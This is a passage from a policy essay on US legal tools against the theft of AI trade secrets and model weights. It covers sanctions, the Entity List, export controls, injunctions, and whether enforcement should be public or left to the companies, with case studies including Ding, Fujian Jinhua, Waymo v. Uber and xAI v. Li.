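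China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions the next day. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the ministry calling them "egregious" and promising unspecified "necessary measures". The ministry also denied that China's progress in AI had anything to do with stealing trade secrets.

### Why an acquittal did not prevent the sanctions

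Two months earlier, on 20 August, a judge had acquitted Ding of economic espionage because the evidence did not show that he intended to benefit the Chinese government. The acquittal does not conflict with the sanctions, because PAIPA does not require a foreign government to benefit from the theft. Ding's convictions for theft of trade secrets still stood, and the State Department relied on them when it announced the sanctions.

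The sanctions could lawfully have gone ahead even if the judge had also thrown out the theft convictions. A judgment of acquittal decides only that the evidence could not prove a charge beyond reasonable doubt. The President makes a separate determination under a looser test and can use intelligence that a jury would not see. The act also accepts a threat to economic health in place of a threat to national security, which people who found the espionage case weak might doubt.

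The case against MiraclePlus is more open to question. In a statement reported by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (*奇绩创坛回应被美国制裁*), the incubator said that it had no contact with American officials beforehand, never invested in Zhisuan and is trying to get the sanctions lifted. *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), compares this denial with the documents. The California court file contains an investment agreement dated 20 November 2023, under which a MiraclePlus fund would pay 5.026 million yuan (about $700,000) for 7% of Zhisuan. However, China's company register has only ever shown one shareholder, Ding. The commentator suggests that the parties may have signed the agreement but never completed it.

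If so, the State Department's main finding about MiraclePlus is wrong, leaving only the fact that Ding presented his company at one of its events. Bank records would probably settle the matter. But MiraclePlus was not a party to Ding's trial, and PAIPA does not entitle a company to a hearing before the sanctions take effect.

The commentator also objects that Ding began taking files in May 2022, so money promised in November 2023 could not have supported the theft. But under the EEA, knowingly possessing a stolen secret is a form of trade-secret theft, so funding a company that was still using Google's files could count as supporting a theft in progress. PAIPA does not define "theft", though, so the government would have to persuade a court that the term includes possession. Its case would also be stronger if it showed that Zhisuan's business depended on the files.

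The sanctions may do modest direct damage to MiraclePlus, because the sanctioned funds invest in yuan, most of their assets are probably in China, and the firm's dollar funds are not on the list. The commentator expects more harm from American investors, banks and customers avoiding anything connected with the firm out of caution. When the US government restricted American investment in China, some American companies likewise suspended work with Chinese partners that the rules did not cover.

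A sanctioned company can ask the Treasury to remove it from its sanctions list, or sue. A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States has little claim to constitutional protection. Judges usually defer to the government and may read classified evidence that the company never sees. But in 2021 a federal judge blocked the Defense Department from enforcing a ban on American investment in Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, because the department's evidence of military ties was too weak. The department then removed Xiaomi from its own list.

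### Sanctions for cyber theft

Before PAIPA, the government could freeze the assets of foreign hackers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This 1977 law gives the President wide control over foreign-owned property once he has declared a national emergency about a threat from abroad. President Obama declared one over cyberattacks in Executive Order 13694 in April 2015, and his successors have kept it in force.

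The order covers people who use computers from abroad to steal trade secrets on a scale that seriously threatens the country. It also covers foreign businesses that use secrets they know were stolen this way. The Treasury can freeze property while it is still investigating, which makes this one of the government's fastest tools.

The order suits the case of the foreign intelligence officer in the previous section, but it is a poor fit for the engineer, who did not hack anything. PAIPA filled that gap because it applies no matter how the thief got the secret.

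The two sets of sanctions can overlap. Reuters' *US imposes cyber related sanctions Russian UAE individuals and entities* (2026) reports that in the Operation Zero case, the Treasury sanctioned four people and three entities, and the State Department also sanctioned three of the seven under PAIPA. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* (2026) reports that the Treasury acted under the 2015 order.

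### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with certain American goods, software or technology without a licence. For most of them, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the export rules. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide which organisations to list. They need only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that an organisation is involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

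An asset freeze binds Americans, but placement on the Entity List also restricts foreigners who sell American goods. A distributor in Singapore is free to sell American chips to a firm whose American assets are frozen, though it risks sanctions itself. If the firm is on the Entity List, the distributor needs an American licence for the same sale. This requirement can matter a great deal to a company that has stolen plans for a data centre and still needs to buy the machines. Placement on the Entity List is one of PAIPA's twelve penalties, but it was not among the five the government chose for the MiraclePlus funds.

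A majority of the committee can add a company to the list, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. A listed company can submit evidence and ask for removal, but it has no further appeal within the government. Congress has also exempted these decisions from the law under which judges ordinarily review agency actions, so in court a company can argue only that the listing was unconstitutional or plainly beyond the department's powers.

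### Export controls on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the first export control aimed at model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, unless their weights were openly published. Few if any models had then passed that threshold. The rule would have required a licence to send the covered weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies from the United States and certain allied countries.

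Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. No comparable control on weights appears to have replaced it.

The general export rules still apply to weights that a company keeps private. An exporter generally needs a licence to send them to a firm on the Entity List, a heavily sanctioned country such as Iran or North Korea, or a Chinese military intelligence body. Sending them to an ordinary private start-up in most other places requires no licence. So the engineer's upload probably breaks no export rule today, although it would have broken the withdrawn rule if her employer's model was large enough and her start-up was outside the exceptions.

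An export case can be much simpler than a trade-secret case. The Commerce Department would have to show that the accused sent controlled weights abroad without a licence, but not that the company had guarded them well or that the accused meant to harm it. The department can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction without proving intent, while a criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful. Such a control would burden honest companies, which would need permission to put their own models in many foreign data centres.

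### An injunction from the Attorney General

Section 1836(a) of the EEA lets the Attorney General ask a federal court to stop any violation of the act. The government must prove the violation only to the civil standard of proof. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours, sometimes before the defendant knows about the case. To keep an order in place until trial, the government must generally show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

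If the FBI learned of the engineer's upload on the day she made it, the Attorney General could ask a judge to order her not to open or share the files and to hand over every copy. If she disobeyed, she could be jailed for contempt of court. Her company could seek the same order under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and in extraordinary circumstances could have federal marshals seize the files without warning her. The Attorney General's power is therefore most useful when a company is unwilling to sue or when prosecutors want to stop the harm while they prepare charges. Neither the Attorney General's suit nor the company's does much against a defendant who has left the country permanently.

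### The Fujian Jinhua case

The government used several of these tools at once against Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese company that was building a memory chip factory. Jinhua was getting its technology from UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. UMC had hired engineers from the Taiwanese branch of Micron, an American rival, and some had brought Micron's designs with them.

On 29 October 2018, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List. Three days later, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Jinhua, UMC and three individuals over secrets it valued at up to $8.75 billion. The department also sued for an injunction to stop the companies from passing on the secrets or selling products based on them in the United States.

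The listing stalled Jinhua's plans for mass production within months, before the criminal case had properly begun. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from the factory, and UMC suspended its part of the project. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A judge tried Jinhua without a jury and acquitted it in February 2024 because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's secrets. By then Jinhua had been on the Entity List for more than five years. The acquittal did not remove it, because the Commerce Department had based the listing on the threat that Jinhua's production posed to American companies that supply the military.

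UMC's plea confirmed that the theft was real, and if the government had waited for a verdict, Jinhua could have spent those five years selling chips based on Micron's designs. But Jinhua lost its main business over an accusation that prosecutors, with years to prepare, could not prove in court. A weak standard of proof is much easier to defend for a measure that lasts only until a court can rule than for one that continues regardless of the ruling. If Entity List placements over alleged theft lapsed after two years unless a judge found the evidence adequate, the government could have stopped the factory just as quickly, and Jinhua would have had a hearing by 2020.

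The listing was effective because Jinhua needed American machines to finish its factory. But a company that receives stolen weights and already has enough chips can run the model even if it is listed.

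## The case for public enforcement

Supporters of public enforcement accept that AI companies are rich and have every reason to guard their secrets. They argue that the companies would still do too little to catch thieves if the government left it to them. The argument has four steps:

1. The theft of frontier AI (the most capable models and the methods for building them) harms people besides the company that owns it.
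2. A company deciding how much to spend on catching thieves counts only its own loss.
3. The law forbids private parties to use some of the methods that catching thieves requires.
4. Without public enforcement, therefore, there will be too little enforcement.

### A worked example

Suppose an employee has copied a company's files but has not yet given them to a buyer. If the buyer gets them, the company will lose $50 million and other people will lose a combined $200 million, perhaps because the files help the buyer break into their computers. An investigation would cost $10 million and have a one-in-ten chance of stopping the handover.

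The investigation is worth $5 million to the company (a tenth of $50 million), so the company won't pay $10 million for it. But it is worth $25 million to society, because it also saves other people an expected $20 million. The investigation ought to happen, but it probably won't unless the government pays for it.

This result depends on the cost of the investigation. At $4 million, the company would pay for it without any help. At $30 million, it would cost more than the harm it could be expected to prevent, so the government should not pay for it either. Public money is justified only if the cost is between $5 million and $25 million.

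The size of the company's own stake matters just as much. If the company stood to lose $1 billion, the same one-in-ten chance would be worth $100 million to it, and it would pay the $10 million no matter how much other people stood to lose. The leading AI companies plausibly have stakes of that size in their best models. So before a theft is complete, a shortage of private money is probably not the main problem, and the argument depends more on the third step.

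Once the buyer has the files, the company has already suffered much of its loss, and jailing the employee will not undo it. The main benefit of pursuing him is that it may deter other would-be thieves, and most of that benefit goes to other companies and the public. Even a rich company may therefore decide that pursuing him is not worth the money.

The first step can also fail. If a rival uses stolen designs to sell a similar service at a lower price, customers gain part of what the owner loses. The owner's loss then overstates the harm to society, and the owner may spend too much on pursuing the thief. Supporters can reply that companies will invest less in research if rivals can steal the results, so customers lose in the long run. That is the usual justification for trade-secret law, and it is sound in principle. The size of the effect is hard to estimate in AI, where investment has boomed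 while the companies complained of theft.

### Which benefits are public goods

Supporters often call enforcement a public good. Economists use this term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Street lighting is a standard example. Private sellers provide too little of such goods because people can enjoy them without paying.

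Deterrence fits this definition fairly well. If a prison sentence in one case deters thieves elsewhere, every AI company becomes safer, including those that refused to help the investigators. But a thief may just switch to an easier target. If a foreign intelligence service gives up on OpenAI and turns to a start-up with three security staff, OpenAI has gained partly at the start-up's expense.

National security fits the public-good argument better. If a stolen model would help a foreign military attack American networks, preventing the theft protects everyone who depends on those networks, and the government could not withhold that protection from people who had not paid for it.

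Knowledge of how thieves work is only partly a public good. A warning about a new method is about as useful to each company when ten receive it as when only one does. But the government can withhold the warning, and often does when the information is classified. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that companies without a way to vet their staff cannot get classified threat intelligence. Victims are also an unreliable source of warnings, because they may prefer not to disclose how the thief got in.

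Recovering a company's stolen property mostly benefits that company. If agents retrieve a stolen business plan, hardly anyone else gains. Recovering model weights before anyone has copied them also benefits the public, because it keeps them from people who might misuse them. How much the public gains from a case therefore depends on what the thief took and who was going to get it, and the secret's market value is a poor guide to that.

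Private firms can supply even a true public good. Governments pay private contractors to build roads, and the FBI's budget could in theory go to private detectives. Supporters therefore need a further reason to use federal agents, which is that agents have legal powers private detectives lack.

### What only the government can do

A company can learn a lot without special powers by reading its own logs, examining the laptops it issued and questioning its staff. The table compares the government's powers with the closest equivalents available to a company.

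| Method | What the government can do | The nearest a company can get |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Enter a suspect's home and copy his devices, with a judge's warrant | Examine its own machines or, in extraordinary circumstances, ask a judge to have marshals seize the files |
| Wiretap | Listen to a suspect's calls and read his messages as he sends them, with a judge's order | Monitor its own network |
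| Arrest | Stop a suspect from boarding a flight | Dismiss him and close his accounts |
| Extradition | Ask another country to hand him over | Sue him where he lives |
| Intelligence collection | Intercept a foreign service's communications and recruit its officers | Hire former intelligence officers and buy reports from security firms |
| Diplomacy | Bargain with the thief's government or threaten it | Lobby its own government |

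Wiretaps are especially useful when a thief has accomplices, since agents can learn who the buyer is before the files move. Trade-secret crimes are among the offences for which Congress allows a judge to order a wiretap. A senior Justice Department official must first approve the request, and the judge must find that ordinary investigative methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous.

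Extradition allows the United States to prosecute hackers who have never entered the country, if they travel to a country that will extradite them. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that Italy extradited a Chinese citizen, Xu Zewei, in April 2026. He faces nine counts, including wire fraud and unauthorised access to computers, over the alleged hacking of American universities and researchers working on COVID-19. China does not extradite its own citizens, so he could not have been extradited from there.

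Intelligence collection may be the most valuable of these powers for protecting weights, because it can uncover a planned theft. If an American agency learns that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone at an AI company, the FBI can warn the company before the weights are stolen. AI companies hire former intelligence officers, but those officers lose access to intercepted messages when they resign.

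Diplomacy is slower and less certain. In September 2015, with American sanctions looming, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage. American officials later accused China of breaking the promise, but no company could have obtained it at all.

### Why companies may not hack back

If a company traces its stolen weights to a server abroad, logging in to delete them would probably be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act has no exception for victims, and owning the secret doesn't give the company a right to access someone else's server. The act also covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications, and the country where the server is located probably has a similar law. The act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies.

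There are good reasons to ban companies from hacking back. Hackers usually work through other people's machines, so the server holding the stolen files may belong to a hospital that doesn't know they are there, and a company that wiped it could do serious harm. A foreign government that found an American company inside one of its ministries' computers might also treat the intrusion as an attack by the United States. And no judge would have checked the company's evidence beforehand. In 2017, Representative Tom Graves of Georgia introduced a bill that would have let victims enter an attacker's computer under certain conditions, after notifying the FBI, but Congress never passed it.

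Companies can sometimes use a court order to disrupt hackers. In December 2021, a federal judge in Virginia let Microsoft take over websites that a Chinese hacking group was using to collect information from its victims. This cut the hackers off from some of the computers they had broken into, without Microsoft having to break into any itself. It would not have recovered files that the hackers had already copied. Hacking back might not recover them either, because a careful thief would keep another copy elsewhere.

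The ban also supports an argument from fairness. A state that forbids victims to go after their own property takes on some duty to do it for them. This duty would hold even if the theft harmed only the company, so the argument does not depend on the first two steps. But the state owes the same duty to the owner of a stolen car, and the argument does not establish how many agents the FBI should assign to AI.

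### When private enforcement works as well

In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) argue that whether society can leave enforcement to victims depends largely on who knows the offender's identity. When victims naturally know who harmed them, the prospect of damages gives them a reason to sue, which puts their knowledge to use. This may be why people enforce contracts mainly through private suits. When offenders are hard to identify or find, as with most crimes, society may have to rely on public investigators.

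Thefts from AI companies fall on both sides of this test. A company usually knows the name of an engineer who left for a rival and often has a log of what he downloaded, but it may have no idea who was behind a network intrusion.

The offender's wealth matters too. Polinsky and Shavell argue that fines are better than prison as long as the offender can pay, because prisons are expensive and a fine only transfers money. Civil damages have the same advantage. But an engineer with $2 million in savings cannot pay for a theft that did $500 million of damage. If the threat of losing his savings does not deter him, the remaining threat is prison, which only the government can impose.

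A private suit should therefore do about as well as a prosecution if the victim knows who the thief is, a court can reach him, he or his new employer can pay, and most of the harm falls on the victim. These conditions broadly held when Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares an owner with Google, sued Uber in 2017. Waymo said that its former engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded thousands of confidential files before leaving, and that Uber had benefited. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million. Prosecutors charged Levandowski only in 2019, after Waymo had its remedy. Hardly any of these conditions hold if the thief is a foreign intelligence officer.

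Other work in the same field casts doubt on the fourth step, that private enforcement alone will be too little. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler had proposed letting private firms investigate crimes, prosecute the offenders and keep the fines. In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner (1974) showed that such firms could enforce the law too much. Because many offenders escape, an efficient legal system sets fines above the harm done by one offence, which lets a public agency deter crime while spending little on detection. A private firm would treat the high fine as a reward and spend more on catching people than the results were worth.

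Their model assumes that the enforcer keeps the fine, that offenders can pay it and that private enforcement costs no more than public enforcement. Fines under the Economic Espionage Act go to the government, so the model does not describe AI companies directly. But in a civil suit over a wilful and malicious theft, a judge can add up to twice the ordinary damages, which acts as a kind of bounty for the company. The result may be too many suits between rich American rivals and too little pursuit of foreign spies.

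A larger bounty would do little about spying by foreign intelligence services, because they will not pay the fine. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, discusses paying the fine to whoever discovers an offence, with air pollution and antitrust violations as examples. Such offenders are often companies with money that a court can reach.

For centuries, England had something like the Becker and Stigler system, with bounties for catching offenders and no public prosecutors. It gradually abandoned that system during the nineteenth century. Landes and Posner suspected that the modern division between public and private enforcement is close to the best one, though they called their findings on this point highly tentative.

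### Who makes the case

Senior officials endorsed public enforcement on 13 October 2026, when they announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) quotes the FBI's director, Kash Patel, who called protecting American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", citing economic strength and national security. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the intelligence agencies remained committed to protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats.

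The FBI's staffing suggests a lower priority, and staffing is better evidence of an agency's priorities than what its director says on the day of an arrest. A week earlier, *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the bureau's counterintelligence squads were losing staff because President Trump and Patel were concentrating on violent crime and immigration.

DiMolfetta reports that H.R. McMaster, the former national security adviser, told the House Intelligence Committee at its July hearing that counterterrorism after the September 2001 attacks had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but at the time of the hearing it had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it had for quantum computing.

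Many supporters outside government start from the imbalance between a company and a state. Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, told the same committee that AI companies' adversaries have abilities "that no private company can match". He wants the government to give the companies classified warnings, help with vetting staff and support in investigations, and the companies to meet serious security standards in return. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case for protecting models that companies use internally. It warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about those models than American leaders do.

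Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that AI companies' security teams are talented but have to work at the pace of a competitive market, while federal agencies have decades of experience with foreign spies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. It puts every AI company below the third level, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and says companies may need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top level.

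The companies have also asked for help against distillation. *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) quotes their appeals from February 2026. Anthropic wrote that "no company can solve this alone" and called for a joint response by AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers. OpenAI asked the government to work with the industry on norms and best practices for defence.

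Two months later, the White House promised to do roughly that. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in a memo that the administration would coordinate with American companies against "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended sharing information about threats and imposing consequences on those who illicitly extract models' abilities.

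Most of these requests are for warnings, vetting and technical advice, and few are for more prosecutions. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) is doubtful about prosecutions. He agrees that companies cannot hold off a hostile state alone, but calls cases like the one against Linwei Ding "fundamentally reactive", because agents catch the spy after he has got in. He prefers government-audited data centres and security clearances for staff. The security writers therefore strongly support public protection of AI companies, but give weaker support to public enforcement, which competes with it for money. The case for enforcement is strongest where it also protects companies, as when an investigation stops a handover of stolen material or uncovers a method that thieves are using elsewhere.

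The argument also has a small public following. *Remind DOJ & FBI to Protect AI Innovation*, a Change.org petition dated 26 February 2026, urges the FBI and the Justice Department to keep investigating the theft of AI research during the conflict with Iran. It suggests that China and Russia might benefit if American agencies concentrated on one region, and asks for closer cooperation between agencies, stronger penalties and clear rules on distillation. It presents no evidence that the conflict had diverted any agents, and describes the danger only as a reasonable possibility.

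### Three versions of the argument

Supporters describe the harm to outsiders in three ways. Officials tend to conflate the first two, but investigators would pursue different thieves depending on which harm they wanted to prevent.

The economic version of the case is about investment. Feith warns that theft threatens the returns on hundreds of billions of dollars of American spending. On this view, the size of the loss is what counts, so a theft by an American rival can matter as much as one by a foreign company. The public-good argument supports this version least, since the owner bears much of the loss and can often sue. This version is also the most open to the complaint that taxpayers are subsidising rich companies.

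The national-security argument for public enforcement depends on who receives the secret. In *Statement for the Record*, Shedd (2026), a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argues that digital code may matter as much in future wars as artillery shells. On this view, agents should worry a great deal about a modest secret going to a foreign military and very little about a valuable one going to another company in Palo Alto. But it is hard to prove where a secret was going. In April 2026, Mahmood told Congress that Ding had intended his thefts to benefit China's national AI programme. Four months later, the judge found insufficient evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government.

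The AI-safety argument for public enforcement is about what a stolen model could do. A developer can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them, but it loses that control once someone else has the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights might run without any of the usual safeguards, and that thieves lack developers' legal, commercial and reputational reasons to be careful. On this view, the weights of the most capable models matter far more than business plans, and a criminal gang may be as dangerous as a foreign state. An idealist who publishes the weights would be one of the worst offenders, but the law on theft of trade secrets may not cover him.

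The safety harm from any one theft is likely to shrink with time. The House Homeland Security Committee's report describes Chinese models with downloadable weights as performing close to the frontier, so a stolen model may soon be little more dangerous than one that anybody can download. It is also unclear how often weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025, while Mahmood cites a report in which unnamed insiders said they believed that states regularly steal weights. Both pieces of evidence are weak, because a successful theft might well stay secret and the insiders offered only their beliefs.

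An FBI squad with time for only one of the cases in this table would choose differently depending on which version its director accepted.

| Theft | Economic version | National-security version | AI-safety version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer takes a training method to an American rival | Matters if the loss is large, though a civil suit may be enough | Matters little | Matters little unless the rival is careless |
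| An engineer takes chip designs to a private company abroad | Matters if the loss is large | Depends on the company's ties to its government | Matters little in most cases |
| A foreign intelligence service copies the best model's weights | Matters a lot | Matters most | Matters a lot |
| A criminal gang steals the weights to run scams and hack companies | Matters less if the gang does not compete with the owner | Depends on whom it attacks | Matters a lot |
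| An idealist publishes the weights | Matters a lot, because anyone can now sell the service | Matters a lot, because foreign militaries can download them | Matters most |

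## The case for leaving protection to the companies

Critics of federal enforcement argue that rich AI companies should pay to guard and recover their own property. If an FBI squad spent a year pursuing a theft from OpenAI, its work would partly benefit one of the most valuable companies in the world. Critics also argue that money does more good before a theft than after it, because nobody can recall weights once a thief has copied them. The owner is usually best placed to guard the weights, which strengthens the case for making the companies pay.

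### Who should pay

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay on protecting models that companies use internally, reports that about 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale in October 2025. For comparison, the FBI's annual budget is about $11 billion. A company whose staff can sell that much stock can afford guards, monitoring software, private investigators and good lawyers. The essay argues that the companies and the people they have made rich should pay for research into better security.

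The company also controls most of the risk. It decides how many people can open the weights, which contractors get accounts and whether a launch waits for the security team. If it puts speed ahead of security, it keeps the extra profit, while taxpayers bear part of the cost when a theft results. Agents who work on its case can't work on others, such as a fraud against pensioners who have no security department and can't hire a law firm.

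The companies' wealth alone is a poor reason to refuse them help, since police investigate burglaries at mansions and the companies pay taxes too. But many American cities fine businesses for repeated false alarms, and concert promoters often pay for the extra officers at their concerts. These businesses either could have avoided the police expense cheaply or created it by doing business. By the same principle, an AI company should pay to pursue an employee who took a business plan to a rival across town. This argument is weaker when a theft mostly harms people outside the company, which is the case supporters of public enforcement have in mind.

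### What a company can win in court

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) gives owners three main remedies.

A judge can issue an injunction ordering the defendant to stop using the secret and return the files. The injunction can also limit what he works on in a new job. But the judge may not bar him from taking the job, and any limits must rest on evidence that he threatens to misuse the secret, not merely on what he knows.

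The company can also win damages for its losses and for any further gain to the thief. If a stolen training method cost its owner $25 million in sales and saved a rival $40 million in research, the damages could reach $65 million. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the judge could add twice that amount, for a total of $195 million. The judge can also make the thief pay the company's legal fees, or make the company pay the defendant's if it sued in bad faith.

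In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can have marshals seize the stolen material without warning the defendant. The company must show, among other things, that the defendant has the material, would hide or destroy it if warned, and would evade an ordinary order. The court keeps what the marshals take and must hold a hearing within seven days. A company that obtains a wrongful seizure can owe damages. But seizing a laptop does little if the defendant has already sent a copy to a server abroad.

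All three remedies require a defendant the court can reach. The DTSA covers conduct abroad if an act furthering the theft took place in the United States, so it can be powerful against a foreign company that does business there. Motorola Solutions sued Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios that had hired Motorola's engineers in Malaysia. A Chicago jury awarded Motorola $765 million in 2020, which the judge later reduced. In 2024 the appeals court held that the DTSA covered Hytera's sales worldwide, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. Unlike Hytera, a foreign state laboratory has no American business to protect.

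When the thief is unknown, a company can sue a "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to demand records from internet providers. This works if an American provider can identify the thief, but it fails against an intelligence officer who rented his server under a false name. When the thief is known but poor, the company may win a judgment he can never pay.

### Waymo, Uber and Anthony Levandowski

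Waymo's suit against Uber, which ended with a settlement worth about $245 million, shows that a private suit can achieve a lot in good conditions. According to Waymo, the engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015, a month before he resigned to start a self-driving truck company that Uber soon bought. Waymo became suspicious when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email showing an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's design. Waymo checked its logs, found the downloads and sued in February 2017.

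In May, Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from work on laser sensors and to return the files. He also referred the matter to the US Attorney for a possible criminal investigation. Levandowski was refusing to testify, citing the Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself, and Uber fired him at the end of the month. The companies settled on the fifth day of trial, in February 2018.

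Prosecutors indicted Levandowski on 33 counts in August 2019. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a document that tracked the progress of Google's self-driving project. In August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, calling the theft the "biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", but let him stay free until the pandemic eased. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun serving the sentence.

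Waymo recovered nearly all of its money through the civil suit. Uber's settlement was worth more than 300 times the roughly $757,000 that Alsup ordered Levandowski to pay Waymo in the criminal case. The suit also led to a first court order within three months, while the indictment took two and a half years. The prosecution added a conviction and the prospect of prison, but the pardon spared Levandowski from serving time.

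But Waymo got its money from Uber. Arbitrators ordered Levandowski to pay Google $179 million in a separate dispute over his employment contracts. He was one of the best-paid engineers in the industry, but even he said he could not pay, and he filed for bankruptcy. If he had taken the files to a company beyond the reach of American courts, Waymo would have recovered far less.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

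xAI's dispute with a former engineer, Xuechen Li, is closer to the cases that AI companies now worry about. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed in San Francisco on 28 August 2025, accuses him of trade-secret theft under the DTSA, breach of contract, fraud and a violation of California's computer-crime law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's account: Li sold about $7 million of its shares, resigned three days later to join OpenAI, and then admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

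xAI had a restraining order within five days. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the hearing on 2 September, where Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue one. He worried, however, that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a criminal case. As with Levandowski, the threat of prosecution gave the engineer a reason to stay silent just when his former employer most wanted answers. A civil jury may hold that silence against a defendant, but it doesn't tell the company where the files went.

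Neither a criminal charge nor a final judgment against Li appears to have followed.

xAI did worse when it sued OpenAI itself. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and gave xAI three weeks to improve it. xAI asked for six months to investigate. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she refused, saying it should have investigated before suing. In June she dismissed the case for good. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* adds that she regarded OpenAI's questions about his past projects as a routine part of hiring.

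A company in xAI's position has a problem even when its suspicions are right. It needs evidence from inside the rival to get past the first stage of a suit, but it usually can't demand that evidence until it has passed that stage. A grand jury can demand documents before anyone has been charged. In xAI's case, OpenAI may have done nothing wrong, and the court may have protected it from a rival's weak claim. Had the case gone further, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used the secrets. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects use to be one of the hardest questions in such cases.

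### Moral hazard

Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. A driver with full insurance may park on a less safe street. Similarly, a company that expects the FBI to protect it may spend less on security.

Suppose a company faces a 4% chance each year of a theft that would cost it $500 million. A new access system would halve that chance for $8 million a year. The company buys the system because it saves an expected $10 million a year (2% of $500 million). If the company expects the government to recover half of its loss, a theft costs it only $250 million, the system saves only $5 million a year, and the company no longer buys it. Taxpayers then pay for investigations that a cheaper precaution would have made unnecessary, and outsiders face twice the risk as they would with the system.

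The moral hazard argument depends on the government recovering what was stolen. Prosecutors can't restore the secrecy of weights that a rival has already copied, so a company would be foolish to rely on them for that. Prosecution can deter thieves, which makes extra security less worthwhile, but a company that then spends less on security is responding sensibly to a lower risk. Moral hazard is therefore a better argument against promising to recover stolen designs than against prosecuting people who steal weights. Nobody seems to have measured how large the moral hazard is at AI companies.

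Supporters of prosecution also point out that the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) protects only secrets that the owner took reasonable measures to guard, so stealing weights that a company left unprotected would not be a crime under the EEA.

The test is real but not very demanding, since courts do not require the best available security. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a civil case about stolen drawings of printing-press parts, Judge Richard Posner wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security", because precautions cost money and slow people down. A company can pass with access limits, logs and confidentiality agreements and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

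Two mishaps at Anthropic in spring 2026, both described in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, show how little trade-secret protection a company would lose under the reasonable-measures test after such a mishap. The company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. It may have lost protection for the exposed code, but not for its models' weights. Then an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users. A defence lawyer could cite this breach at a trial over stolen weights, but it would not by itself prove that Anthropic's measures were unreasonable.

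Prosecutors could require more of companies by giving priority to those that meet a recognised security standard. That would reward careful companies, but it would also leave the worst-guarded models with the least protection, and the people harmed by a stolen model have no say in how the company guards it.

### Why weights are worth guarding

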